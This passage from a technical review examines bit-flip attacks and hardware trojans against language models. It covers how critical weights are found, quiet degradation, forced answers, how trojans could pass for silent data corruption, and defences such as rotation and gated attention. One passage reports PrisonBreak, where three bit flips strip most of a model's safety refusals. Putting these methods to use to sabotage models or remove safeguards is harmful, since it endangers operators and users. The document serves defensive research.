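The measured failure rates imply about 178 critical bits in OPT-125M and about 115 in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 52 billion bits in these matrices. For LLaMA2-7B the estimate is about three, but it is based on a single failure, and the true number could be as high as 19. All these figures are too high if some failures needed several flips together.

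For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate is far above the one or two critical bits that the search found in the integer weights. The experiments differ in how they store the weights and define failure, so the two numbers needn't match. But a search that tests 100 candidates can easily miss most of a model's critical bits.

*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared five published methods for selecting bits. Each method picked 64 bits in each of three models, and the researchers flipped the bits one at a time, restoring the model after each one. The table shows how many flips raised perplexity on WikiText-2 from its normal value of between 8 and 14 to at least 1,000.

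| Selection method | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionBreaker, which includes GenBFA | 61 of 64 | 48 of 64 | 0 of 64 |
| Progressive Bit Search | 2 of 64 | 6 of 64 | 3 of 64 |
| Three other methods together | 6 of 192 | 4 of 192 | 0 of 192 |

A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust. AttentionBreaker found no critical bits in Gemma-2-2B, but Progressive Bit Search found three. Guo and colleagues cite an attack that flipped 500 sign bits in an older model, Qwen-1.8B, and left its SST-2 accuracy at 94 percent. They then found more than 70 bits in the same model that were each enough to break it.

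The result for Llama-2-7B conflicts with the estimate from random faults. If the model had 61 critical bits in the random-fault trials, about 18 of the 1,000 trials should have failed, but only one did. The likely reason is that the two groups converted the weights to integers differently. Flipping the highest bit changes a weight by about as much as the largest weight that shares its scale. Liu and Chen used a separate scale for each output of a matrix, while Wang and colleagues used one scale for the whole matrix. If the largest weight in the matrix is 2 but the largest one feeding a particular output is 0.1, flipping the highest bit of a weight feeding that output changes it by about 0.1 in Liu and Chen's scheme and about 2 in Wang's. The number of critical bits therefore depends on the storage format as well as the model.

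Model size is a poor guide to the number of critical bits. Among the Qwen3 models in bf16, the smallest had the most critical bits on MMLU, but the 14-billion-parameter model had more than twice as many as the 4-billion-parameter one. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* that smaller models are more fragile and that the most sensitive bits are in the attention and output layers, but they describe parts of their method unclearly, which makes their evidence hard to assess. Their figures also fit the claim about sensitive layers poorly, because average accuracy after a flip was lowest for the feed-forward blocks, at 18.3 percent, compared with 29.3 percent for attention.

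### Flips that carry over to derived models

Developers often build a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, by adding an image component to an existing language model and training the combination further. This training changes the weights, so a bit that is critical in the original language model might not be critical in the new model.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the bit positions they had selected in three language models also mattered in vision-language models built on them. They flipped bits at those positions in nine vision-language models, three per language model, without searching again. In the models built on Llama-2-7B, each of the 64 AttentionBreaker positions at least halved accuracy when flipped. In the models built on Mistral-7B, 62 or 63 of the 64 did so. In the models built on Gemma-2-2B, none did, but 5 or 6 of the Progressive Bit Search positions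 did.

In Llama-2-7B itself, only one of the 64 AttentionBreaker flips halved accuracy on MMLU. This doesn't mean that the original is more robust, because a flip could reduce it to guessing without halving its accuracy. Its normal accuracy was 47.1 percent and guessing scores 25 percent, a loss of only 47 percent. The image questions had no listed answers to guess from, so accuracy on them had more room to fall.

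The results agree with the finding that chat versions of two models keep their super weights at the original positions. An attacker could study a public model and target a private product built on it without access to the product's exact weights. The attacker would still need to know which public model the product uses and be able to change a particular bit on the machine running the product.

### What an attacker would gain

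An attacker might want to do more than break the model. In studies, chosen bit flips have caused several kinds of damage, some of which would be much harder for an operator to notice than others.

- **Visible collapse:** one to three flips can reduce a model with billions of parameters to gibberish or unusable answers.
- **Quiet degradation:** Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SilentStriker*, used 50 flips to lower an 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 65.7 to 7.6 percent on GSM8K while its text stayed fairly fluent.
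- **Prolonged output:** Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BitHydra*, used one to four flips in each of ten models to make at least 90 percent of test prompts run to the limit of 2,048 tokens.
- **Chosen answers:** Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, used 3 to 14 flips to make three models give selected false answers to two test questions.

Attackers can also flip bits to weaken a model's safety training. Xu and colleagues describe PrisonBreak, a 2024 attack in which three bit flips reduced LLaMA-2-7B's refusals of harmful requests by 86 percent, while the model kept 98 percent of its accuracy on ordinary tasks.

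The evidence for quiet degradation is weaker than it appears from the figures. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how natural the text was out of 100, telling it to be generous and to ignore whether the text was correct or coherent. The score for Llama's GSM8K answers fell only from 66 to 63, but perplexity rose from 19.5 to 60.4. The damaged model named Mauna Kea as the world's tallest mountain, which a reader could take for an ordinary hallucination. But when asked for the boiling point of water, it replied that it was looking for a simple answer, and a user would probably notice that something was wrong.

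A single bit flip can damage a model without lowering its accuracy much. In Llama-2-7B, Progressive Bit Search chose 64 bits, and for at least 14 of them, flipping just that one bit made the model give the same answer, usually "A", to more than half of the MMLU questions but reduced its accuracy by less than 10 percent. An operator who looked only at the total score could miss this, but counting how often the model picked each letter would reveal it.

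Longer output would raise an operator's computing costs for every user. Most of the ten models in the experiment normally produced 200 to 400 tokens per reply, so reaching the limit meant five to ten times as much text. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) describes an attack with the same goal on mixture-of-experts models, which corrupts the routers that choose the experts.

Control over particular answers was less precise than Guo and colleagues suggest. The altered models scored between 36 and 52 percent on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Xu and colleagues measured 71 to 75 percent for 8-bit versions of the same three models before any flips. The two groups may have tested the models differently, but a gap this large suggests considerable harm to unrelated answers. Making Qwen3-8B answer both questions with names unrelated to the topic also took 32 flips, compared with four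 for plausible wrong answers.

### How far fragile bits and outliers coincide

Wang and colleagues suspect that activation outliers partly explain why Gemma-2-2B was so much harder to damage than the two larger models, but they did not test this. Their explanation is consistent with the earlier removal experiments, in which zeroing the massive activations did far less harm to Gemma-2-2B than to the other two. Three models are too few to separate the effect of outliers from the effects of size and design.

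The location of the critical bits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also suggests a link to massive activations. Many of these bits are in the down projection of the second layer, which Guo and colleagues call layer 1 because they count from zero. Mao and colleagues traced the massive activations in a model derived from Llama-3.1-8B to layer 2, which is the same layer if they count from one.

This would also help explain how a model can have a few super weights but dozens of critical bits. The very large input that a super weight multiplies also feeds thousands of other weights in the same matrix, and it amplifies an error in any of them. One extreme activation could therefore make errors in many weights damaging, including weights that could be removed without harming the model. The single points of failure traced in OPT-125M fit this pattern, since they all multiply outlier channel 706.

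However, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has fragile bits in more than one matrix. When the researchers excluded the second layer's down projection from the search, they still found 18 critical bits, mostly in the first layer's down projection. Flipping them could cause harm by disturbing the input from which the second layer produces its massive activations, or in some unrelated way. In Gemma-3-12B, the critical bits cluster in layers 11 to 17 out of 48, and that model hardly got worse when Owen and colleagues zeroed its massive activations.

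Liu and Chen tested the effect of outliers most directly, by changing the outliers themselves. They first used Progressive Bit Search to flip bits one at a time in eight 8-bit models, and perplexity passed 100 after 2 to 18 flips. They then repeated the search on the models with their rotation defence, which spreads out the large activations. Perplexity passed 100 at the 79th flip in OPT-125M and the 99th in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the other six models stayed below that threshold for all 100 flips. Concentrated activations therefore make these models easier to break, at least with this search method, though a method designed for the rotated weights might need fewer flips.

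Super weights and massive activations are much less closely linked to the subtler attacks. The bit flips that prolonged output or forced chosen answers were in the final matrix, which scores each token in the vocabulary. Changing a token's weights there directly changes how likely the model is to produce that token, so these attacks would probably still work in a model without super weights or massive activations.

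Outliers account for some of the bits that cause collapse, but the studies don't establish what share. To measure it, researchers could flip each critical bit while holding the massive activations at their normal values, and see how often the model still fails. They would also have to check for new large values, since a flip can create an outlier as well as destroy one.

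## Does concentration make arithmetic trojans easier?

An attacker who can choose which stored bits to flip often needs only one to ruin a model. Someone who tampers with a chip's arithmetic circuits has a different kind of access, because those circuits process billions of weights and the attacker can't simply pick one. The claim that concentration makes such tampering easier rests on four premises:

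1. A few values in the model have extreme leverage.
2. Faulty arithmetic would reach those values.
3. Corrupting them would give an attacker something useful.
4. The change would escape notice.

All four have to hold for the same trojan. The argument fails if, for example, the errors large enough to do harm are also too obvious to hide.

Concentration in extreme values helps an attacker only if the trojan is limited, for example in the size of its errors, how often it makes them or which calculations it affects. A trojan that could replace any result with an enormous number would ruin even a model whose computation was spread evenly over all its values.

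### Demonstrations so far

No published experiment seems to have tested an arithmetic trojan on a language model that generates text. The closest is Heidary and Joardar (2026), *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, which simulated a chip whose tampered multipliers make more errors as the chip ages. After four simulated years, a BERT model that labels sentences as positive or negative had lost about 15 points of accuracy, compared with 55 points for Darknet, an image classifier. Heidary and Joardar suspect that BERT lost less because its test has only two possible answers, and they expect larger losses on harder language tasks, which they did not test.

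*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) demonstrated hardware trojans on two image classifiers, with roughly 270,000 and 1.5 million weights, running on a small FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The most damaging trojan lowered accuracy from 93.0 to 10.1 percent on handwritten digits and from 84.2 to 10.0 percent on small photographs, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

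*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) combined trojans for specialised accelerator chips with slightly altered image classifiers, the largest of which has about 138 million parameters in its standard form. On the tampered hardware, the classifiers mislabelled 93 to 100 percent of images carrying the attackers' mark, while their accuracy on other images fell by at most 2.8 points.

The HAMLOCK team excluded ordinary graphics chips, on which many language models run, because it was interested in small devices with custom chips. Team member Swarup Bhunia expects the method to carry over to language models on specialised chips and says that work on this is under way, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*. The team has not published results for language models.

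Ahmed and colleagues also cite a 2026 article by Dharavath and colleagues on trojans in transformer accelerators. They describe the loss of accuracy as severe but don't say whether the transformer processed language. *CacheTrap* (2025) describes a trojan for language models, but it corrupts memory, not arithmetic.

Most of these attacks did not depend on values that were already extreme. *Tiny Changes, Big Drops*, a 2026 conference paper, is closer to the argument about leverage, because its trojans tamper with parameters the researchers chose for their effect on the output. The trojans gradually reduced the accuracy of LeNet-5, a small image classifier running on an FPGA, to as little as 15.2 percent. However, they changed parameters rather than multiplications, and LeNet-5 has only about 60,000 parameters. The experiment supports the general idea that critical values make good targets,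 but it doesn't show that a trojan in the arithmetic of a large chip could hit them.

### Small circuits and small errors

The first premise has the best support. Llama-7B fails without one particular weight, and LLaMA2-7B fails when researchers set four activations to zero. But these experiments removed the values completely, so they provide little information about errors of a few percent.

A "small malicious change" to a chip can mean that the trojan adds few components or little area, or that the wrong result it produces is close to the correct one. These two kinds of smallness are almost independent, since a few extra components can be enough to change a number completely. In Amgain and colleagues' designs, the trojan added at most about 0.1 percent to the circuit's area but could change an image's label.

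An attacker could also try to build sensitivity to hardware into a model, instead of using a weakness that was already there. Different types of chip often produce slightly different results for the same model, for example because they add numbers in a different order. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) explains that these deviations rarely change a classifier's answer, even though the whole chip is different. The paper explores whether an attacker could alter a model beforehand so that the deviations do change its answer.

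A small trojan can therefore do great harm even without concentration. Concentration would make small *errors* dangerous only if the model needed its critical values to be precise.

The evidence suggests that the concentration of massive activations doesn't make arithmetic trojans easier. In 2024, Sun and colleagues replaced these values with their averages over other texts, which did no measurable harm to LLaMA2-7B even though the values naturally vary between texts with a standard deviation of about 5.5 percent. If the values follow a normal distribution, about one text in 20 deviates from the average by more than 11 percent, so the replacement probably introduced some errors of that size. By comparison, rounding a number to bf16 changes it by at most about 0.4 percent. A trojan that caused errors of up to 5 percent in these values would therefore probably have no visible effect, but nobody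 has tested this with faulty arithmetic.

In LLaMA2-13B, replacing the massive activations with their averages left perplexity at 4.88 and changed mean accuracy from 71.94 to 71.92 percent. This result is just as clear, but it supports a narrower inference because these activations vary by only about 1 percent, so the replacement introduced smaller errors.

Even larger errors might do limited damage, as a calculation shows. Suppose a token in LLaMA2-7B has massive activations of 2,557 and −1,507, its ordinary values have a root mean square of 0.3, and all RMSNorm gains are 1. The table shows what the next block receives if a fault changes only the first value.

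| Change to the value of 2,557 | The two values after RMSNorm | Cosine similarity to the correct vector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 and −32.5 | 1 |
| Falls by 5 percent | 54.4 and −33.7 | 0.9997 |
| Falls by half | 41.4 and −48.8 | 0.94 |
| Doubles | 61.4 and −18.1 | 0.97 |
| Grows tenfold | 63.9 and −3.8 | 0.89 |
| Becomes zero | 0 and −64.0 | 0.51 |

Even a tenfold error leaves the vector pointing in roughly the same direction, because RMSNorm limits how large any entry can become. The calculation doesn't measure how well the model would write, and some attention heads might be very sensitive to a similarity of 0.89. But the result is consistent with the finding that moderately enlarging super weights does no harm.

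Outlier features may be less tolerant of errors than massive activations. Dettmers and colleagues believe that even tiny errors in them matter, although their compression results don't prove it. The idea is plausible partly because outlier features are large at most tokens and vary from token to token. In the team's 6.7-billion-parameter model, a 5 percent error in a value of −40 would be 2, more than a fifth of the range in which the most common outlier usually stayed. If the model uses this variation as information, as the link with word frequency in BERT suggests, an error of that size could erase some of that information. A massive activation that acts as a constant carries little information of this kind.

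Massive activations also matter much less in some models than in Llama. Zeroing them once barely changed perplexity in eight of the 17 models that Owen and colleagues tested. The first premise therefore holds for large errors in many models, but it probably fails for errors of a few percent in massive activations. It has not been tested for small errors in outlier features.

### Which numbers a faulty multiplier would process

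An error in a stored weight affects every token because the weight has a fixed role in the model. A MAC unit has no fixed role, because the software keeps sending it different numbers to multiply.

A weight matrix is usually much larger than the grid of MAC units, so the software typically cuts it into blocks that fit the grid. It loads one block of weights, passes the tokens' vectors through the grid, stores the partial sums and loads the next block. The unit that handles a particular weight depends on how the software cuts the matrix. The cuts may change when engineers update the software, process more texts at once or split the model over a different number of chips.

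Suppose a single grid of 256 × 256 units processes the roughly 6.5 billion weights in LLaMA2-7B's matrices, and the software spreads them evenly. Each unit then handles about 99,000 weights, and only one of the 65,536 units handles the super weight. If one unit is defective and its position is unrelated to the model, there is about a 0.0015 percent chance that it handles the super weight. If the software assigned the weights to different units for each text, the defective unit would process the super weight in about one text out of 65,536, or about 15 times a day in a service that handled a million texts daily.

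The defective unit would also corrupt the products of its other 99,000 weights, or one product in 65,536. OPT-125M usually kept working with one weight in 420 wrong, so a model could probably tolerate these errors if they were limited in size. Serious harm would then depend largely on whether the unit happened to process a critical value. Concentration therefore makes the worst case for a single faulty unit much worse, but an attacker would find it hard to cause.

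Ahmed and colleagues distinguish accelerators that share processing units across layers from "dataflow" accelerators, which assign dedicated units to each layer. In a dataflow accelerator, a tampered circuit always serves the same part of the model, so the attacker doesn't have to predict what the software will do. But a dataflow accelerator needs enough circuits for the whole model at once, so it suits the small classifiers that Ahmed and colleagues tested much better than a model with billions of weights, which normally runs on shared units.

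The attacker would also have to know which model the chip will run. The dimensions with massive activations differ from model to model, and even between training runs of the same model. Customers use a chip long after its design is finished, and they will probably run models on it that did not exist when the attacker made the change. Quantization changes the numbers that reach the multipliers, and sometimes which circuits process them. Rotation spreads the large activations over many dimensions, so a target that was correct for the original model may no longer exist.

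On the other hand, some critical values stay in nearly the same positions after the original training. Chat versions of Llama and Mistral models keep their super weights in the same positions, and many critical bits in language models are also critical in the vision-language models built on them. So an attacker who expected a chip to run products based on one popular open model could better guess where the critical values would be. But this solves only part of the problem, because a fixed position in the model can still correspond to different circuits on the chip.

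An attacker could avoid the problem by changing the design of the MAC unit, since a chip contains thousands of copies of it. The defect would then reach every value, ordinary ones as well as critical ones. Heidary and Joardar simulated this kind of broad tampering. After four simulated years, about 16 percent of all possible input pairs risked a wrong result in their 8-bit multiplier. BERT-base depends heavily on two outlier dimensions, but Heidary and Joardar did not examine whether errors in such dimensions caused the drop in accuracy. They did not design the attack for a particular model, so it did not need concentration to work.

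Concentration is more useful to an attacker who can corrupt memory, because a stored weight has an address and keeps its role. A survey of secure AI hardware by Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) distinguishes attackers who can reach only off-chip memory, those who can reach on-chip structures, and those who insert trojans during design or manufacture. Results on super weights and critical bits apply most directly to attackers who can change stored weights. The second premise is true of defects that affect all multiplications, but it is weak for a trojan meant to hit one particular value on a shared chip.

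### Sabotage is easier than control

*Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026), which proposes protections for language models on small devices, lists several threats, including corrupted output, attacker-controlled output, denial of service and slow, hidden degradation. Concentration helps an attacker with some of these much more than with others.

Ruining a super weight or a massive activation mostly produces gibberish, which is enough for sabotage. Heidary and Joardar assume an attacker who wants to reduce accuracy, disrupt operations or damage the chip maker's reputation. The harm could be serious if many organisations relied on the same chips and the failures came at a critical time. The attack would require a malicious manufacturer or supplier, but it is not absurd to assume one. *Evil from Within* (2023) demonstrates a trojan in a commercially available accelerator. The researchers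 assume a very capable attacker, but they expect well-organised groups to be able to carry out such an attack.

Even so, concentration may not help a saboteur much. A trojan that stopped the chip would also disrupt the service, and it would work on any model. Concentration would be useful mainly to a saboteur who wanted the model's answers to get worse while the chip kept running.

Controlling the model's answers is harder, and the values with extreme influence are poorly suited to it. Many massive activations barely change from one input to another, so they contain almost no information about the current text. Changing one can disable later layers, but there is no obvious way to use such a change to make the model recommend a particular product or name a particular person. When Yu and colleagues removed Llama-7B's super weight, the model favoured common words and punctuation, not any particular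 false statement.

Attacks that did control the output used other parts of the model. The bit flips that made models give chosen answers or keep writing until they reached the length limit were in the final matrix. The HAMLOCK trojans could force an image classifier to give a chosen label, but the researchers had altered the classifier for this purpose. Hardware attacks can therefore control a model's output, but these results don't support the claim that naturally extreme values make this easier.

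An intermediate possibility is that a model continues to write well but reasons badly. Su and colleagues saw something similar when they switched off DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts, which raised perplexity only moderately but ruined the model's scores on reasoning tests. A competitor or hostile government might value that kind of damage more than gibberish. But switching off whole experts is a much larger change than getting a few multiplications wrong, and the damaged model repeated itself so often that a user would soon notice. Nobody seems to have shown that partial errors in critical values can weaken reasoning without such obvious signs.

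The third premise is therefore sound if the attacker wants sabotage. There is little evidence for it if the attacker wants control.

### How long a trojan could stay hidden

A permanent, severe error in a massive activation would be hard to hide. Models such as LLaMA2-7B use these constants in practically every text, so a chip that always got them wrong would produce gibberish in almost every reply. The buyer would notice the first time the chip ran the model.

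An attacker could make the error rarer, but rarer errors do less harm. If a trojan ruins a fraction $p$ of replies at random, the probability of seeing at least one ruined reply in $n$ tests is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A tester needs about 300 replies for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure when $p$ is one in 100, and about 30,000 when $p$ is one in 10,000. At the lower rate, the trojan might pass a short acceptance test, but it would ruin only about 100 replies in a million. A user who received a ruined reply would probably repeat the request and get a normal answer.

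A trojan that acted only at a chosen moment could avoid this trade-off, because its failures would not be random. But an attacker who can control the timing has less need to target the few most important values, since a burst of very large errors in ordinary values could also ruin a reply.

Rare errors could also pass for ordinary faults. Real chips sometimes produce wrong results without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that these errors usually come from hidden defects that appear only under certain conditions or after long use. An occasional wrong result is therefore not evidence of tampering. Amgain and colleagues argue that the failure caused by their trojan would look like a random glitch, but they did not test whether engineers would see it that way.

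The effects of silent corruption vary enough that they could help hide a trojan. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that it can resemble harmless numerical noise, but can also cause sudden jumps in the loss or lasting changes to a model's parameters. In other training experiments, the loss could stay close to normal while the parameters drifted from their correct values. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), the largest immediate error is not necessarily the most harmful, because some errors fade while others distort later updates.

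These results concern training, where the damage can become part of the saved model and outlast the faulty chip. They do not show that corrupting massive activations or super weights would be an effective way to cause such damage. The dimensions that will carry the massive activations are not yet fixed when training starts, and a network still in training can partly compensate for a missing value, as BERT did.

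Making a trojan look like an accidental defect would also protect the attacker more than it would protect the trojan from being removed, because operators have good reason to remove a chip that gives wrong results, whatever the cause. Accidental defects usually affect individual chips, whereas a change to the design affects every chip made from it, so many similar failures would look suspicious.

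Slow degradation is another way to avoid early detection. In Heidary and Joardar's simulation, accuracy stayed roughly constant for the first years and then declined, so a test at purchase would have missed the problem. The trojans in *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* also reduced accuracy gradually. But both attacks eventually caused large losses, and an operator who kept measuring accuracy would see the decline. The critical values in Llama may be less suited to a slow decline, because small errors in them probably have no effect. Performance might stay normal for a long time and then fall quickly once the errors became large enough.

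The evidence that the trojan circuits are undetectable is weaker than the papers suggest. Amgain and colleagues call their trojan undetectable because it adds so little area and power, but they did not run hardware tests on it. Ahmed and colleagues showed that their trojans passed the design software's standard simulation and hardly changed the chip's speed. This reveals a gap in one design process, but other checks might have found the trojans.

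The fourth premise is false for a permanent error that destroys a critical constant. It is plausible for rare, delayed or gradual errors, but to use these an attacker would usually have to accept less harm or gain more control over the chip.

### What concentration adds

Models without massive activations or super weights would still be vulnerable to faulty arithmetic. Xie and colleagues found that a very large error in an ordinary entry of the hidden state can disrupt normalization. A trojan that makes such errors therefore doesn't need to find the few values the model already depends on. Gemma-3-12B hardly depends on its massive activations, but it still has single points of failure.

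Concentration matters more when errors are limited in size, as they often are in integer arithmetic. The best evidence is that Liu and Chen's four larger 8-bit models no longer collapsed under random bit flips once the researchers rotated the vectors. However, those errors were in stored weights and stayed in the same places throughout each test, whereas a faulty multiplier would not necessarily affect the same products each time.

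A direct test would simulate the same faulty multiplier in a text-generating model with and without rotation, varying the size and frequency of the errors. If the rotated model still worked under errors that ruined the original, concentration would help the attacker. If both failed at about the same error level, the damage would come from large errors in general and have little to do with the model's few extreme values.

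## Ways to spread out or guard the critical values

Rotation is one of several defences for models that depend on a few values. Developers can train a model so that it never forms extreme values, engineers can spread the values over many dimensions in a finished model, and a running system can check its own results. Researchers developed most of these methods for other purposes or for random faults, so how well they work against a tampered chip often has to be inferred.

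| Defence | Corrupted weights in memory | Faulty arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Training without extreme values | Probably helps, untested | Probably helps if errors are limited in size, untested |
| Rotation | Helps in tests on 8-bit weights | Helps in theory with some kinds of error, untested |
| Checks on stored weights | Detect most changes | Don't detect it if they only compare the weights |
| Checks on matrix products | Detect changes only if the checksums come from a clean copy | Detect errors above a tolerance |

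### Training without extreme values

Massive activations give attention heads a place to put attention they have no other use for. The 2024 paper that named them tried to make them unnecessary by giving each head an extra key $k'$ and value $v'$, which the model learns in training and which are the same for every text. If $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $s'$ the score of the extra key, the head's output becomes

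$$o = \frac{\sum_i e^{s_i} v_i + e^{s'} v'}{\sum_i e^{s_i} + e^{s'}}$$

When an attention head has no useful token to attend to, it can now attend to the extra key-value pair instead of the first token. Adding this pair removed the massive activations in GPT-2, the only language model in that experiment.

Owen and colleagues trained new models to see whether the remedy works more widely. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the extra pair again made the massive activations much smaller, but the model scored lower throughout training on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation. In a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters, the largest activation did not shrink.

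Two other remedies were tried on the Llama-style model. Target variance rescaling adjusts the weights during training to keep their spread close to a set value. Dynamic Tanh replaces each normalization layer with a bounded function applied to each entry separately.

| Change to the 1-billion-parameter model | Largest activation | Median | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% |
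| Extra key and value | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6% |
| Dynamic Tanh | 47 | 1.8 | 49.9% |
| Variance rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
| Extra key and value, variance rescaling | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0% |
| Dynamic Tanh, variance rescaling | 45 | 1.3 | 50.3% |

The usual definition of a massive activation gives odd results here. Variance rescaling alone shrinks the largest activation to a sixth of its original size, but it still counts as massive because it is more than 1,000 times the median. Adding only the extra key and value makes the largest activation grow, yet it no longer counts because it is only about 490 times the median. Owen and colleagues still count that remedy as a failure, sensibly, because a larger median doesn't make the largest value less extreme for the hardware.

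None of the remedies stopped attention from concentrating on a few tokens, so an error in the keys or values of those tokens could still affect much of the text.

Dynamic Tanh might also limit the damage from a hardware fault, because one wrong entry in the hidden state would no longer rescale all the others. Owen and colleagues did not inject faults, so this remains a prediction.

#### Gated attention

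A gate lets a head reduce its own output, so the head doesn't need a sink token to absorb its attention. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 versions of this idea. The basic form is

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $Y$ is the output of the attention heads, $X$ is the normalized hidden state and $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix. If an entry of $XW_\theta$ is −4, the gate lets through only 1.8 percent of the corresponding output.

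The best version gives each head its own gate. It lowered the first token's average share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. In mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, it also lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and raised accuracy on MMLU from 58.8 to 60.8 percent. Qiu and colleagues report that gating adds less than 2 percent to the running time. Gating is therefore more attractive than the extra key and value, which lowered accuracy in both of Owen and colleagues' models.

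According to the summary in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026), separate gates for each head reduced the average largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. A gate shared by all heads also made the activations smaller, but the first token still received 30.1 percent of the attention. This agrees with the training experiments of Sun and colleagues, in which changes to normalization nearly eliminated massive activations but not attention sinks.

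Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect of gating, but their models had only about a million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about large ones. Developers already use gating in much larger models. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, has gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers and linear attention in the rest.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether gated models resist hardware faults better. They would probably resist some faults, because an error in a weight does less harm when the weight multiplies a smaller activation. But removing massive activations wouldn't remove every weak point, as the critical bits in Gemma-3-12B show.

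The gate's own arithmetic could also go wrong, but the damage is limited because a gate value always lies between 0 and 1. At worst, an error switches off a useful output or lets through one that the gate should suppress.

#### Training with faults

*Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) instead trains models on faulty arithmetic. The researchers set random blocks of four neighbouring inputs to zero in nearly all the large matrix products, with a probability between 0 and 20 percent. This imitates a circuit that detects an error in its running sum and discards the last four additions.

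The down projection in LLaMA-3.2-1B adds 8,192 products for each output, in 2,048 blocks of four. At the highest fault rate, it would lose about 410 of these blocks. A model trained under these conditions can't safely depend on any single product, so the method should discourage it from concentrating critical values in a few places.

This method comes closer than most defences to addressing a faulty chip, because it deals with errors in the arithmetic. But it assumes that the chip detects its own errors and replaces the wrong values with zeros, whereas a tampered circuit could pass on a large wrong number. The experiment also kept normalization free of faults.

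All these methods have to be part of training, so they can't protect a model that already exists unless its developers train it further.

### Rotation

Rotation works on finished models. It uses an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which changes the direction of a vector but not its length. For such a matrix, $QQ^\top$ is the identity matrix, and multiplying by the identity changes nothing. If $X$ holds the input vectors and $W$ the weights, then

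$$XW = X(QQ^\top)W = (XQ)(Q^\top W)$$

Engineers compute $Q^\top W$ once and store it in place of $W$. The running system then only has to compute $XQ$ before each multiplication.

Take the inputs 6 and 0.2 and the weights 0.1 and 0.5. The products are 0.6 and 0.1, and the result is 0.7. A simple rotation for two numbers is

$$Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

It turns the inputs into 4.38 and 4.10, and the weights into 0.42 and −0.28. The products are now 1.86 and −1.16, which again add up to 0.7.

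Suppose a fault adds 0.25 to one stored weight. Without rotation, the result is wrong by 1.5 or 0.05, depending on which weight the fault hits. With rotation, it is wrong by about 1.10 or 1.03. Rotation reduces the worst error but makes the smallest one about 20 times larger. It replaces a few very harmful positions with many moderately harmful ones, and it works because the model has enough redundancy to absorb moderate errors.

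Spreading a value $a$ evenly over $n$ dimensions leaves $a/\sqrt{n}$ in each, so the benefit grows with the number of dimensions. In OPT-125M, the channel behind the single points of failure reaches about 6. Spread over 512 dimensions, it would contribute about 0.27 to each, which is close to the size of the ordinary values around it.

#### Results of Rotated Robustness

Rotated Robustness, the method of Liu and Chen, ranks channels by their largest value in sample texts and spreads the highest-ranked ones most widely. They compared it with QuaRot, a rotation method that other researchers designed for compression. Both methods prevented all failures in 1,000 random-fault trials on each of four models:

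| Model | Failures without rotation | Highest perplexity without rotation | With Rotated Robustness | With QuaRot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 226 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 153 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 1 | 934 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 32,500 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

The absence of failures is strong evidence that rotation helped Qwen2.5-7B. The other three models rarely failed even without protection, so the much lower peaks in perplexity are better evidence that rotation helped them too.

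QuaRot did just as well in this test, so people who already rotate a model to compress it may get much of the protection without intending to. The main advantage of Rotated Robustness is speed. On an Nvidia H200 graphics chip, it added 5.2 to 14.1 percent to prompt processing time, compared with 13.9 to 68.2 percent for QuaRot. Rotated Robustness added 0.5 to 9.8 percent to the time to generate each token.

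In a control experiment, Liu and Chen kept the rotation the same but assigned the channels to it at random. After 100 chosen bit flips, LLaMA2-7B had a perplexity of about 181,000 with the random assignment and 5.31 with the ranked one. Computing the rotated vectors took the same amount of work in both versions, so the protection came from spreading the largest channels.

Liu and Chen also asked how many bits an attacker would have to change in the rotated model to recreate a failure that a single flip had caused in the unprotected one. For the one failure they tested in each of three models, it took 1,906 bits in OPT-125M, 6,133 in Qwen2.5-7B and 12,197 in LLaMA2-7B. An attacker could succeed with fewer flips by causing a different failure. In the earlier search for damaging bits, 79 flips were enough to break the rotated OPT-125M.

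#### What rotation leaves exposed

Liu and Chen tested faults only in the 8-bit weights of the large matrices. They did not test faults in the embeddings, the normalization gains, the data that describes the rotation, or the scales that convert integers back to ordinary numbers, where one wrong scale can alter a whole group of weights.

Normalization gains need a separate defence because they multiply each dimension by a different number, so the result depends on whether they are applied before or after the rotation. The identity above therefore doesn't hold if engineers simply move the rotation past the gains. This is a serious gap for a model like Gemma-3-12B, whose critical bits seem to lie mostly outside the integer weights.

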